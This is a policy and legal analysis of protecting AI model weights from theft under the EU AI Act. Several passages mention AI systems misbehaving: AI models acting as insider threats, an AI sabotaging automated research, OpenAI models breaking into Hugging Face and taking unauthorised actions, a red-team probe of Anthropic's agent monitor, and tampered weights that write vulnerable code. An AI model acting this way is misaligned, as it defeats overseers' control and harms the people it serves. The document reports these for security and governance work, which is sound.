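One starting point is to estimate how soon a downloadable model will match the provider's own. According to estimates cited by Zhang, the best downloadable models are six months to a year behind the best closed ones. D4 is four months behind the best closed models, so a downloadable model should match it in two to eight months. On average, stealing D4 would bring a thief's capabilities forward by that much.

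Free models may catch up in programming long before they catch up in biology, so an average can hide a dangerous exception. A few months can also be enough to cause permanent damage. However, a leading state with its own strong models might gain almost nothing from D4.

Delmond also has to ask who would use the stolen model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Google DeepMind's reasons for recommending only SL2 for models that give a certain level of help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to DeepMind, the people who would gain most from such help have low to medium resources and are unlikely to be able to steal the weights.

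This approach sensibly matches security to risk, but it assumes that whoever steals the model will be the one who uses it. Gekker and colleagues point out that an adversary could strip the safeguards from a stolen model and redistribute it at scale. A gang could sell copies. An intelligence service would probably keep the model secret, but someone could steal it from the service. Using a stolen model is also fairly cheap. In 2024 Nevo and colleagues estimated the computing cost at under half a US cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words.

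Delmond therefore traces several paths for D4:

- A foreign service uses D4 to find flaws in hospital networks. It could already attack hospitals, but D4 lets it attack more of them at once.
- A gang sells D4 to other gangs, which gain abilities they couldn't have bought elsewhere.
- A service steals D4 and then loses control of it. Terrorists who could never have robbed Delmond download a copy.
- A service alters D4 so that it writes vulnerable code, and thousands of European companies install the results.

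The third path is less likely than the first but could be much worse. It also means Delmond can't ignore state thieves just because those states already have capable weapons scientists.

Including state attackers also affects the model's safety tests. The Code requires evaluators to get at least as much out of a model as the misuse actors in the relevant scenario could. If the scenario involves a state that has stolen the weights, Delmond has to remove the refusals, give the model good tools and retrain it for the task, as the state would, rather than just test the public version with clever questions.

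Even then, a good result is only weak evidence that a system is safe. Zhang quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian MPs in February 2026 that current tests can show a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. The same month, Anthropic said it couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction.

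### Stop, delay, detect or accept

Delmond now decides what to do about each attacker.

| Attacker and aim | Decision for D4 | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL3, theft | Stop | Complete the SL3 benchmark, secure the Frankfurt copy, and cut the number of engineers who can read the weights from 40 to eight |
| SL4, theft | Stop most attempts, delay and detect the rest | Hardware limits on data leaving the training and research systems, and outside testers with experience of state operations |
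| SL4, tampering | Detect | Compare the weights in use with a signed original every day |
| SL5, theft | Detect and accept what remains | Monitoring, and a plan for a more secure site |
| SL5, sabotage | Accept, but limit the damage | An encrypted backup at a second site |

Delaying a theft can be almost as good as stopping it. In the earlier example of a 1-terabyte model, a thief slowed by a hardware limit would need about 456 days to copy even a quarter of the compressed weights. A free model should match D4 within eight months, so the thief would finish long after D4 had lost its advantage. Such a limit works only on systems that send out little data, so it can't be used on the servers that answer customers.

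Detecting a theft lets Delmond warn the AI Office, close the route before the next model arrives and tell customers to expect new kinds of attack, though it doesn't bring the stolen copy back. To detect leaks of insights, RAND suggests "canary traps", which use deliberate misinformation. A company could give each team a slightly different version of a document, so that it can trace a leaked copy to a team.

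The backup protects Delmond against sabotage but gives thieves one more copy to steal. The daily comparison would detect changes made to D4 after training but not poisoned training data, because the signed original would contain the same hidden behaviour.

Under Measure 4.2, a Signatory may go ahead with a model only if the model's systemic risks are acceptable by the criteria in the Signatory's own Framework. Delmond can accept that an SL5 attacker might steal D4 only because it judges the remaining harm to be small. If it judged otherwise, it would have to improve its security, restrict the model or stop.

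A provider could also make the model less useful to a thief. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) includes filtering hazardous chemical and biological material out of the training data. A stolen model would then not have learned that material, although a well-equipped state might be able to train the model on it.

### Planning for models that don't exist yet

The decisions for D4 may be wrong for its successors. Delmond expects one of its future models to be able to carry out AI research without human help, and it makes this capability its next systemic risk tier. Thiergart and colleagues, whose SL5 draft is mainly for companies near this point, note that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028.

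Delmond's best estimate for reaching the tier is December 2028, with a 10 per cent chance of reaching it by December 2027. Delmond calculates the latest possible start for each security measure by subtracting the time the measure takes.

| Measure | Time needed | Latest start for December 2028 | Latest start for December 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get security features into a new chip | 36 months | December 2025 | December 2024 |
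| Construct a shielded building | 24 months | December 2026 | December 2025 |
| Set up staff vetting and monitoring | 12 months | December 2027 | December 2026 |

Even if its best estimate is right, Delmond has to start the building this month and is a year too late to influence the chips. If the early date is right, it can finish only the vetting in time.

The Code's estimate of when a Signatory will reach its next tier can cover any period ahead, while the Framework assessment, due at least every 12 months, covers only the following year. A provider that relied only on the Framework assessment would notice the new tier too late to build anything. Delmond should use the tier estimates to choose its start dates and the Framework assessment to correct them.

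The Code also requires an earlier assessment if a company has reasonable grounds to believe that its Framework will no longer be adequate. If a model in training learns much faster than Delmond predicted, the security team shouldn't wait for the annual assessment.

Starting everything at once would be expensive, and the forecast may be wrong by years. Delmond can keep the option to build, as Nevo proposes at the national level, by paying EUR 2 million for designs and permits now and deciding in June, after the first tests of its next model, whether to spend EUR 80 million on construction. The delay moves the likely opening to June 2029, which increases the risk that the model is ready before the building.

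Delmond also needs a rule for that case. METR's sample framework requires the security to be in place before the company develops a model that reaches the tier, not just before it releases one. This order is right because a thief can copy the weights as soon as training produces them. If the building isn't ready, Delmond has to pause training below the tier or find a secure site elsewhere. Nevo suggests that small government pilot facilities could provide emergency protection for models found to be dangerous after training, but Europe would have to build its own facility or borrow one.

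### What to write down

The threat model feeds into the Security Goal and the Model Report. Delmond's Security Goal could read:

> Delmond protects its models against crime syndicates, insiders (including AI models) and routine operations by foreign intelligence services. It also expects leading states to mount top-priority operations against any model that can carry out AI research without human help, and will have protections against these operations in place before training produces such a model.

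The Model Report for D4 needs more detail. Short entries for the three classes might look like this:

> **SL3 attackers.** These are crime syndicates and dishonest employees who want to sell D4. Their main routes are software flaws, bribery and the copy at a customer's site. Delmond estimates that they will make five attempts a year, each with a 1 per cent chance of success once the work below is complete, which gives about a 5 per cent chance of a successful attack each year. Delmond has decided to stop these attackers, so it will secure the customer's copy before release and complete the SL3 benchmark by March 2027. It will review this entry if a criminal group breaks into a comparable company.

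> **SL4 attackers.** These are foreign intelligence services that want D4 for hacking or want to alter it. Their main routes are those above, plus devices in the data centre and agents among the staff. Delmond estimates that they will make ten attempts a year, each with a 1 to 5 per cent chance of success. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds in a year is 10 to 40 per cent. Delmond aims to stop most attempts and to delay and detect the rest. It considers the remaining risk acceptable because it expects free models to match D4 within eight months. It will review this entry if they don't, or if a government warns of an operation against Delmond.

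> **SL5 attackers** are leading states that make Delmond a top priority. They could use any route, including several at once. Delmond estimates the risk at 0.6 to 32 per cent over three years, with very low confidence. For D4, it has decided to detect attacks and accept the remaining risk, because these states already have comparable models. It doesn't accept this risk for a model that can automate AI research, and will not train one before a suitable site is ready.

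An official can challenge each part of these entries. The weakest part is probably the reason for accepting the SL4 risk, since 40 per cent a year is a high chance of theft and eight months is a long time for a hospital under attack. Delmond might have to show that D4 adds little to what foreign services can already do, or reduce the chance of theft before release.

Delmond also needs to keep these entries up to date. For its most capable models, a Signatory normally updates the Model Report at least every six months, and sooner if one of the listed conditions occurs. Delmond should therefore choose conditions that somebody can observe, because "if the threat increases" is too vague to trigger an update.

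### Common errors

The most damaging error is to leave out an attacker because the company can't stop it. If Delmond had deleted the SL5 entry because no affordable defence would work, it would also have lost its reasons for monitoring, keeping a backup and refusing to train a more dangerous model without a better site. Whether the law lets a provider accept such a risk is a separate question, and no one can assess it unless the provider's documents include the attacker.

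The opposite error is to add a single line about "nation states" to the threat model and change nothing else. If the entry doesn't include what the attackers want or how they might get it, the security team can't use it to decide which defences to build, and it can make the company look better protected than it is.

The Code allows a provider to report a range with an explanation, which is more honest than a figure given to a decimal place when the estimate comes from multiplying uncertain numbers. If the chance of an SL5 operation could be anywhere from 1 to 15 per cent, a final figure of 3.7 per cent is misleading.

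A company may also forget to protect the threat model itself. Delmond's threat model lists the unguarded copy in Frankfurt, the number of engineers an attacker might find useful to bribe, and the attacks Delmond has decided to accept. It therefore belongs on the list of assets, with access restricted almost as tightly as access to the weights.

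## Which attackers do providers say they defend against?

Real providers don't publish threat models as detailed as the one for Delmond, the invented provider. Most large providers publish safety frameworks, which are policies on how they will test for dangerous capabilities and what protections they will add as their models improve. Some of these frameworks name the attackers a company means to keep out. A few companies also report on their own security, but outsiders have tested very little of what they report.

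### Signatories and their Security Goals

In the summer of 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains the security commitment. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

None of the seven signatories appears to have published its Security Goal. The Code doesn't require them to, because the Goal goes to the AI Office in the Model Report. A company's published framework is therefore only indirect evidence of what it has told the AI Office. The company may well have named more attackers to the AI Office than in its framework, but it would struggle to explain naming fewer.

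### Eight companies compared

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares 12 published frameworks. It covers seven of the companies in the table below, but not Mistral. The Anthropic entry is based on version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and its 2026 risk reporting. The OpenAI entry combines its 2025 framework with its 2026 announcements. The other entries describe 2025 versions, and companies revise these documents often (Anthropic revised its policy five times between February and July 2026).

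| Company | Attackers in scope | Attackers excluded | What triggers stronger security | RAND level named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Most non-state attackers, unsophisticated insiders | Targeted state attacks, a few non-state groups with state-level resources, sophisticated insiders | Help with chemical or biological weapons, automated research | SL4, as a recommendation to the whole industry |
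| OpenAI | None named in its 2026 announcements | None named | "High" or "Critical" ability in biology and chemistry, hacking or AI self-improvement | None |
| Google DeepMind | Those that match the RAND level | Not listed | Help with weapons or hacking, accelerated or automated AI research | SL2 to SL4, depending on the capability |
| Microsoft | Most cybercrime groups and insiders, for "high" risk models | Not listed | High or critical risk in weapons, hacking or autonomy | None, though the wording resembles SL3 |
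| Amazon | Unauthorised access in general | Not listed | Critical ability in weapons, hacking or automated AI research | None |
| Meta | Hacking and theft in general | Not listed | High or critical risk in hacking or in chemical and biological weapons | None |
| xAI | Motivated non-state actors | States, by implication | No separate trigger for weight security | None |
| Mistral | No framework in METR's comparison | – | – | – |

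No company in the table promises to stop a leading state today. Anthropic says it does not, and xAI's wording implies the same. Amazon's and Meta's promises are harder to interpret, because "unauthorised access" could cover all attackers or only those a company thinks it can stop. Meta also limits its promise for critical-risk models to what is technically feasible and commercially practicable.

Google DeepMind and Anthropic come closest to agreeing on when to defend against state attackers. Both associate SL4 with models that can automate AI research. DeepMind recommends SL2 for models that help people with limited resources build weapons, and Anthropic asks only for precautions against "opportunistic theft" at a similar threshold. However, DeepMind lists SL4 among its own recommended security levels, while Anthropic presents it as a standard the whole industry should meet.

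### Anthropic's ASL-3 standard

Anthropic sorts its protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which are unrelated to RAND's SLs. It first applied ASL-3 in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4, as a precaution because it couldn't rule out that the model needed this level. ASL-3 combined filters against dangerous requests with measures to protect the model's weights from non-state attackers.

The 2025 standard covered criminal groups, hacktivists, terrorist organisations and corporate spies. It also covered state programmes that use untargeted techniques, such as sending the same fake login page to thousands of companies. Including these programmes added little to the standard, since defences that stop mass phishing by criminals usually stop it when governments do it too.

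In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic listed the attackers that ASL-3 leaves out:

- state-sponsored programmes that specifically target Anthropic, for instance through new combinations of exploits or by compromising an insider
- a small number of non-state actors (about ten) that have state-level resources or backing and can develop new attacks using zero-days
- sophisticated insiders.

The "ten" in the second item seems to refer to groups worldwide, whereas the "ten" in the Code's definition of non-state threats refers to people in one operation. A gang that fits the Code's definition would therefore normally still be within ASL-3's scope.

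Anthropic's exclusion of sophisticated insiders covers more people than the term suggests. It defines a sophisticated insider as someone who has standing access to systems that process the weights, or can request temporary access. The definition depends on access rather than skill, so a careless engineer with the right permissions counts. Read literally, it could also include staff at the cloud companies that run Claude. An intelligence service would most want to recruit people with this kind of access.

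Until May 2025, Anthropic excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers it said it would defend against. It widened the exclusion that month, when it also activated ASL-3, and gives two reasons in the policy's change log. First, the weapons scenario it feared involved many people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a trick that defeats the filters than from theft. Second, the scenario for automated AI research mostly involved sabotage by the AI itself, so stolen weights mattered less.

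The first reason holds only if the thief doesn't share the model. If the thief redistributed it, as Gekker and colleagues warn, many people would gain the access Anthropic feared. Few employees could steal the weights, but that also offers little protection because a state needs to recruit only one.

By February 2026 Anthropic had a different explanation, writing that defending against sophisticated insiders and the most capable states "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". It acknowledged a limit on its ability to stop such attacks, but did not argue that they are unlikely or harmless.

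The insider exclusion also doesn't fit the Code, which requires every Signatory's Security Goal to cover insider threats, including people who infiltrate a company for industrial espionage. If Anthropic had copied the ASL-3 scope into its Security Goal, the Goal would probably fall below the Code's minimum, but there is no public evidence that Anthropic copied it. Anthropic says it will use separate documents where regulation goes further than its policy, and it already has a separate compliance framework for California's AI law, which also covers weight protection.

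When Anthropic explained its decision to sign the Code, it argued that policies need to stay flexible and gave its recent clarification of which attackers ASL-3 covers as an example of learning from practice. *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, credits the ASL-3 standard with clearly defining who is in scope and who isn't, which most of the frameworks in the table do not do.

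### What Anthropic promises now

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. Earlier versions committed it to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI. The current policy separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The table shows how this affects security.

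| Capability | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation to the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helps people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve ASL-3 | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Replaces the rare experts needed to develop new ones | At least ASL-3, applied to more potential uses | Security roughly in line with SL4 |
| Automates or dramatically accelerates AI research | Research projects on unusually strong security, and central monitoring of AI development | Security roughly in line with SL4, and controls on every insider up to the chief executive |

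Anthropic qualifies the SL4 recommendation by saying that developers should defend against the strongest plausible attackers that are not "bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime". If two rival states joined such a regime, their developers would no longer have to treat each other as threats to their model weights. No such regime exists, so the condition currently excludes no attackers.

The recommendations in the right-hand column become commitments in two situations. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is alone in reaching the most advanced threshold, it will delay development until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all its leading competitors can make such a case, it will match or exceed their protections. Anthropic concedes that it often won't know enough about its competitors to tell whether either situation applies.

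In November 2026 Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold for accelerated AI research, based on what it expects from future models rather than on what it has observed. Anthropic recommends that developers in this position have security close to SL4, but its own plan requires only research projects and better monitoring.

Anthropic defends this gap by arguing that a company that stopped development alone would let less careful developers take the lead. The argument has some merit for the security of model weights. If several companies had equally capable models, a state would steal from the one with the weakest security, and better security at Anthropic would protect only Anthropic's weights. But the argument fails when one company is ahead, because an attacker who wants the best model can steal it only from that company, and weak security elsewhere doesn't make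 that theft any less harmful.

### What Anthropic reports

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report lists ten security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave sensitive systems, a second employee's approval for access to the weights, a ban on unapproved software on staff devices, and hourly logins for privileged cloud accounts. Several match measures in RAND's SL3 benchmark. Anthropic doesn't publish the data rate limit, so outsiders can't calculate how long a theft would take. It says it has tried to align its security programme with general standards such as ISO 27001, but doesn't state a RAND security level.

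Anthropic's second Risk Report, from August 2026, did not change which attackers were in scope. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a review on the security blog rud.is, says Anthropic stated that no frontier developer, including itself, could currently stop sophisticated insiders and states with new zero-day attacks. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying which six. Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* argues that the company should no longer treat states as out of scope when the theft of its newest internal model would be "extremely bad".

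Anthropic also expects the problem to get worse, for three reasons. It is adding computing power from suppliers with uneven security, and it thinks attackers' abilities are growing faster than defences. The third reason, as rud.is summarises it, is that stricter customer checks and defences against distillation make it harder to get unrestricted answers from the legitimate service, which makes stealing the weights comparatively more attractive.

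Anthropic has started work on stronger defences. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap of May 2026, it justified its most ambitious security projects by saying that the world's best-resourced attackers might one day target it. At the time, it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October, it had built a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security, mostly to measure how much the security would reduce productivity. It had not focused on physical security of the same standard.

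Anthropic plans to run some models in isolated environments in the near future. It also aims to complete a strong majority of a list of security improvements by July 2027, but the public version doesn't show which attackers these would stop. In the same roadmap, Anthropic warns that it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers". The prototype is progress towards the kind of network RAND requires at SL5, but it tested how staff would work, and nobody has shown that it would keep out a state.

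### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

OpenAI's framework has two main capability levels, High and Critical. The 2025 version required OpenAI to stop developing any model that reached Critical until it had specified safeguards and security controls for that level. This requirement became relevant in August 2026, when OpenAI could no longer rule out that GPT-6 Astra would be rated Critical for hacking.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced stricter controls for its most capable models, including isolated test environments, restricted network access, and "enhanced model weight protections and encryption". OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet the new requirements. The announcement doesn't name an attacker or a security level, so it is evidence that OpenAI strengthened its protection of the weights, but not that a state would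 find them hard to steal.

OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September and released the model two days later. By then it had identified two ways Astra could cause severe harm: malicious people could use it, or the model could take unauthorised actions itself. OpenAI doesn't list theft of the weights separately. Theft arguably belongs in the first category, because a thief is a malicious user. But the safeguards OpenAI describes for malicious use are refusals, classifiers and account checks, which don't restrain someone running a stolen copy.

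Some of the work on containing models should also help protect their weights from theft. After its models broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused certain frontier training for two weeks to strengthen isolation and network controls, and it held back a large training run until 28 August. Controls that make it harder for a model to leave a network also make it harder for a spy to copy weights out of it, but OpenAI hasn't published enough detail to show how much harder.

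Under the Critical rating, OpenAI therefore commits to stronger security in general, but does not publicly commit to stopping SL4 or SL5 attackers. This omission is notable because a model with that rating can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems, abilities an intelligence service would want.

### What outsiders have checked

Most outside assessments grade documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, from the non-profit SaferAI, scored 12 companies in December 2025 against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent and Cohere lowest at 8 per cent, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that adopted the best practice of every competitor would have scored 54 per cent.

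The category that includes protection against theft had a median score of 21 per cent. SaferAI found that companies often promise to develop protections later instead of specifying them in advance, and use phrases such as "as appropriate" that make a broken promise hard to prove. It assessed whether commitments existed, not how good they were, and acknowledged that practice may differ. A low score therefore doesn't mean a company's servers are easy to break into. Anthropic's score predates its 2026 rewrite.

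In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) searched public documents from more than a dozen companies for passages relevant to each safety and security measure in the Code's third draft. For most of the measures, they found relevant quotations from at least five companies. Much of the draft therefore had some precedent in industry, but a relevant quotation can describe much less than the measure required. The researchers say they didn't judge legal compliance. Their paper appeared on 11 July 2025, a day after the final Code, which dropped the draft's SL3 and SL4 requirements.

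In *Security*, a talk in May 2025, Lisa Thiergart estimated that actual security at most leading laboratories was between SL2 and SL3, with perhaps a few very advanced ones starting on parts of SL4 and some still much lower. Thiergart co-leads the task force behind the draft SL5 standard and has worked with people across the industry. Some weights were still stored on researchers' own machines, including laptops, whereas SL3 calls for central, dedicated storage.

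Thiergart called the figures a personal estimate and noted that companies don't publish their levels. Leading an SL5 project also gives Thiergart a reason to stress how far companies have to go, but few people without such a role could have seen inside several laboratories. The estimate is now a year and a half old, and the companies have spent heavily on security since then.

The outside reviews of 2026 covered topics related to weight security but did not test it. METR reviewed the section of Anthropic's February Risk Report on automated AI research, the capability for which Anthropic recommends SL4. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that a staff survey Anthropic had cited provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of the survey's sample size and question framing.

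The closest thing to a practical test concerned AI models as insiders. In February and March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. According to rud.is, the employee found several new weaknesses, and Anthropic has fixed some of them. Three weeks of work by one person is much less effort than even an OC3 operation would involve, which suggests a patient attacker with an account inside the company could find more.

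No outside team appears to have published an attempt to steal a frontier developer's weights using an intelligence service's methods. The best public evidence is therefore Anthropic's statement that no developer could stop the most capable attackers. The statement is more credible about Anthropic than about its competitors, because Anthropic can't inspect their networks and a company has little to gain from exaggerating its own weaknesses. The AI Office is better placed to compare companies, because the Code requires Signatories to check that their security works and to describe their measures in the Model Report.

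## Does an adequate level of cybersecurity mean stopping SL4 and SL5 attackers?

None of the large providers promises to stop a leading state, and Anthropic says no frontier developer could stop the most capable states. If "adequate" cybersecurity meant stopping SL4 and SL5 attackers, the leading providers would probably all be in breach of the AI Act until somebody built defences that don't yet exist. A standard that required stopping only criminals would let a company lawfully keep an extremely dangerous model where a foreign intelligence service could steal it.

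### Considering an attacker and stopping it

A provider can be required to consider an attacker without being required to stop it. Similarly, a hospital beside a river has to include floods in its emergency plan, but if the river floods the building anyway, that doesn't prove the plan was unlawful.

Article 55(1) requires providers both to assess and mitigate systemic risks, including their sources (point (b)), and to ensure adequate cybersecurity protection (point (d)). A provider that never considered whether a state could steal its model has done the assessment badly, even if its defences are good. Once a provider has considered this and concluded that a state probably could, it has done that part of the assessment, but it must still show that its protection is adequate.

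The Code ties the two duties together more closely, because a Signatory has to name every expected attacker in its Security Goal and then implement measures that "meet" the Goal. On a strict reading, a Signatory that expects an SL5 attacker would be in breach for as long as nobody can stop one, however much it spends. Companies would then have a strong reason to leave such attackers out of their Goals, which would defeat the purpose of having one.

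A more sensible reading is that protection can be partial. RAND defines an SL4 system as one that will likely thwart most OC4 operations, and Commitment 6 requires acceptable risk rather than zero risk. A Signatory can therefore meet its Goal by stopping an attacker, slowing it down or making the stolen model less useful, if the remaining risk is acceptable.

### Three readings of "adequate"

**Reading "adequate" as a fixed minimum near SL3** would tell every provider what to build and prevent any from undercutting competitors by spending less on security, but it fits the Act poorly. Recital 115 calls for measures appropriate to the risks involved, and a single level would be too high for a fairly harmless model and too low for a very dangerous one. The Code's drafters also considered an SL3 minimum and removed it. The Code still sets a similar floor, since every Signatory's Goal must cover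 criminal groups with OC3 resources, but this can't be a ceiling because the Goal must also cover other expected attackers.

On one reading, the adequate level of cybersecurity rises with the damage a thief could do with the model. Recital 115 and the Code both support this reading. The Code requires the Security Goal to reflect the model's capabilities and lets Signatories add measures as those capabilities grow.

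Suppose, for illustration, that the theft of one model would cause EUR 50 million of harm and the theft of another EUR 5 billion. If the weaker model has a 20 per cent chance of being stolen, its expected harm is EUR 10 million. To keep the expected harm of the stronger model equally low, its provider would have to cut the chance of theft to 0.2 per cent. If states alone have a 5 per cent chance of stealing the stronger model, its expected harm is at least EUR 250 million, however well the provider defends against criminals. A provider that follows this reading therefore has to defend against states eventually, even though the text does not mention them.

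An adequate level of cybersecurity could mean whatever level the state of the art allows. The Code's glossary defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice. Under this reading, it wouldn't be enough for a company to match its competitors. It would have to adopt proven measures that most of the industry hasn't, which today might include confidential computing for more of its servers.

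The wording of Article 55 counts against this reading. Point (a), as reproduced in *Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, requires model evaluations "reflecting the state of the art", but point (d) requires only "adequate" cybersecurity. The Code, by Samwald and colleagues, similarly requires at least state-of-the-art methods for evaluating models and for modelling and estimating risk, but Commitment 6 doesn't use the phrase.

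A recital of the Code partly restores the state-of-the-art standard. Signatories recognise that appropriate measures will "often" require at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the systemic risk. This is a strong presumption, since few companies could conclusively rule out the theft of a frontier model. But it is a reason for providers to do more, and they cannot use it to justify stopping at what is currently possible if the result is still too dangerous.

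The table applies the three readings to Delmond, the invented provider in Rotterdam, which meets most of the SL3 benchmark.

| Reading | Its current model, D4 | A future model that can automate AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed minimum | Complete SL3 | SL3 is still enough |
| Rises with harm | Complete SL3, then reduce the risk from SL4 attackers until it is acceptable | Strong protection against SL4 and SL5 attackers, or no model |
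| State of the art | Adopt the best proven measures, even if D4's risk is modest | Adopt the best proven measures, even if a state could still get through |

The harm-based reading fits the text best and gives a sensible result in both columns. The other two readings supplement it by setting OC3 as the minimum that a Signatory must plan for and the state of the art as the usual standard for its security measures.

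The European Commission's October 2026 report on Commitment 8 takes account of proportionality and *effet utile*, two general principles of EU law. *Effet utile* means that a provision should be interpreted so that it has a practical effect. Applied to Article 55(1)(d), it counts against letting a provider call any level of security adequate, while proportionality counts against demanding SL5 from every provider.

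### When a dangerous model has to wait

The case for requiring protection against states rests mainly on Commitment 4 of the Code, which governs whether a Signatory may go ahead with a model. The Signatory sets and justifies its own criteria for acceptable risk under Measure 4.1. It may proceed under Measure 4.2 only if the model meets those criteria with a safety margin.

The risk from theft is part of this decision. Suppose a company concludes that a leading state could probably steal its next model, and that the theft could contribute to mass casualties. If that risk is unacceptable under the company's own criteria, the company has to reduce it before proceeding, even if it has already bought the best security on the market. Measure 4.2 contains no exception for risks that are expensive or currently impossible to reduce.

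The Code therefore does not explicitly require SL5, but in some cases a Signatory could comply only by reaching a similar level of security or by not having the model.

The responses listed in Measure 4.2 include keeping the model off the market, restricting access, withdrawing or recalling it, and adding safety or security measures. Some of these do little against theft, because a spy can also copy an unreleased model. Keeping D4 off the market would help only if Delmond also removed the copy in Frankfurt and moved the remaining weights to a network with fewer connections. If that was still too risky, Delmond would have to delete the weights, or stop training before they became dangerous.

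Each Signatory writes its own criteria, and these determine how strict the requirement is. A company could declare a 40 per cent yearly chance of theft acceptable, but it would have to justify that figure to the AI Office and explain what the thief would gain. Even a fairly high chance of theft may be tolerable if the likely thief already has a comparable model and would keep the stolen one secret. The figure would be very hard to justify if the model would give a state or its customers a new way to kill many people.

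A company might also repeat Anthropic's argument that stopping while others continue only helps less careful competitors. Some safety frameworks contain "marginal-risk" clauses for situations like this. According to the CADE Project, the AI Office said at a July 2026 meeting of the Signatory Taskforce that companies should use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. The AI Office was discussing companies that advance their models in response to unsafe competitors, and the published summary doesn't mention weight security. But the same reasoning would make it hard for companies to routinely use a competitor's poor security as an excuse.

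### Can the law demand what nobody can do?

Critics of an SL4 or SL5 requirement can appeal to proportionality. In EU law, a burden is proportionate if it is suitable for its purpose, no milder measure would work as well, and its costs aren't excessive relative to its benefit. An SL5 requirement is open to challenge on all three conditions. Some of RAND's experts doubted that any system could significantly hinder a top-priority operation. Filtering weapons-related material out of the training data might reduce the danger more cheaply. Nevo's proposed facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars, which a provider with a model of modest risk could never justify.

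This is a good argument against a uniform requirement, but a weaker one against a requirement for the few most dangerous models, because proportionality depends on how the cost compares with the harm. A measure that costs EUR 80 million is excessive for a model whose theft would cause EUR 5 million of damage, but may be cheap for one whose theft could cause billions.

RAND's SL4 benchmark calls for about 100 security staff, which is more people than some start-ups employ. The Code lets small and medium-sized companies comply in simpler ways, but its examples concern reporting. It does not say that they may expose a dangerous model to a greater risk of theft than a large company may. A small company can still choose its methods. It could rent a secure facility, limit the model's abilities or keep only one copy of the weights, where a large company might build its own data centre.

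A more fundamental objection is that no SL5 system has been proven, and a law that demands the impossible is unfair to anyone who tries to obey it. But the Act doesn't require anyone to build a frontier model. Similarly, an airline that can't make a new aircraft safe has to keep it on the ground, even if its engineers have tried everything. The comparison is imperfect, because aircraft crash because of their own defects, whereas the threat here is a hostile government that adapts to the defences. A regulator should therefore accept more uncertainty about security against states than about aircraft safety, but it doesn't have to accept every model.

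That hostile government is also why many people regard defence against states as a public task. Under the EU treaties, national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state. A company can't expel diplomats, intercept a foreign service's communications or threaten retaliation, and it would probably commit a crime if it hacked the attackers back. It is odd to fine a company for failing to stop a large force of professional spies that its own government also failed to stop.

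Governments can't provide all the protection either. A counter-intelligence service may warn Delmond about an agent, but it won't decide how many engineers can read the weights or whether a bank in Frankfurt gets a copy. Delmond makes those decisions, and they affect how much work the agent has to do. Banks and telephone companies aren't expected to fight a war, but they already have to protect themselves against foreign hackers.

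The two responsibilities are compatible if a provider that can't handle an attacker alone has to ask the government for help before it proceeds. If the government refuses, the provider has shown that it took the threat seriously, but the model is no safer. Under Measure 4.2, the provider would still have to restrict the model, delay it or show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

The objections are weaker for SL4 attackers. Routine state operations are more common than SL5 attacks, many of the defences are already on sale, and those defences also help against criminals who use AI. A provider whose model would be dangerous in the hands of a foreign intelligence service should therefore expect to need most of an SL4 defence, or a convincing substitute. SL5 protection is harder to demand, and for most models the provider can probably meet the duty by detecting attacks, limiting the damage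 and honestly describing the remaining risk.

### A break-in at the Bulgarian tax agency

No court has interpreted "adequate" in Article 55(1)(d), but the EU's Court of Justice has ruled on a similar word in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 32 of the GDPR requires organisations that handle personal data to ensure a level of security "appropriate to the risk".

In July 2019, the media revealed that hackers had broken into Bulgaria's National Revenue Agency and published personal data online. The attack affected more than six million people, and several hundred sued. One of them, known in the case as VB, asked for 1,000 leva (about EUR 510) because she feared somebody might misuse her data. The agency replied that it had taken precautions and wasn't responsible for a malicious attack by outsiders.

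The Court of Justice's *VB v Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023), case C-340/21, rejected the simplest position of each side:

- A successful break-in doesn't by itself prove that the security was inappropriate. The GDPR sets up a system for managing risk and doesn't claim to eliminate it.
- An organisation doesn't escape liability merely because outsiders carried out the attack. It may be liable if its own failure to comply with the GDPR made the attack possible.

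A national court first has to identify the risks, including their likelihood and severity, and then check whether the security measures suited them. It must look at what the measures were, how the organisation applied them and what they achieved in practice, not only what the organisation intended. The organisation has to prove that its security was appropriate. An expert's report alone isn't enough to prove this, and the court needn't order one in every case.

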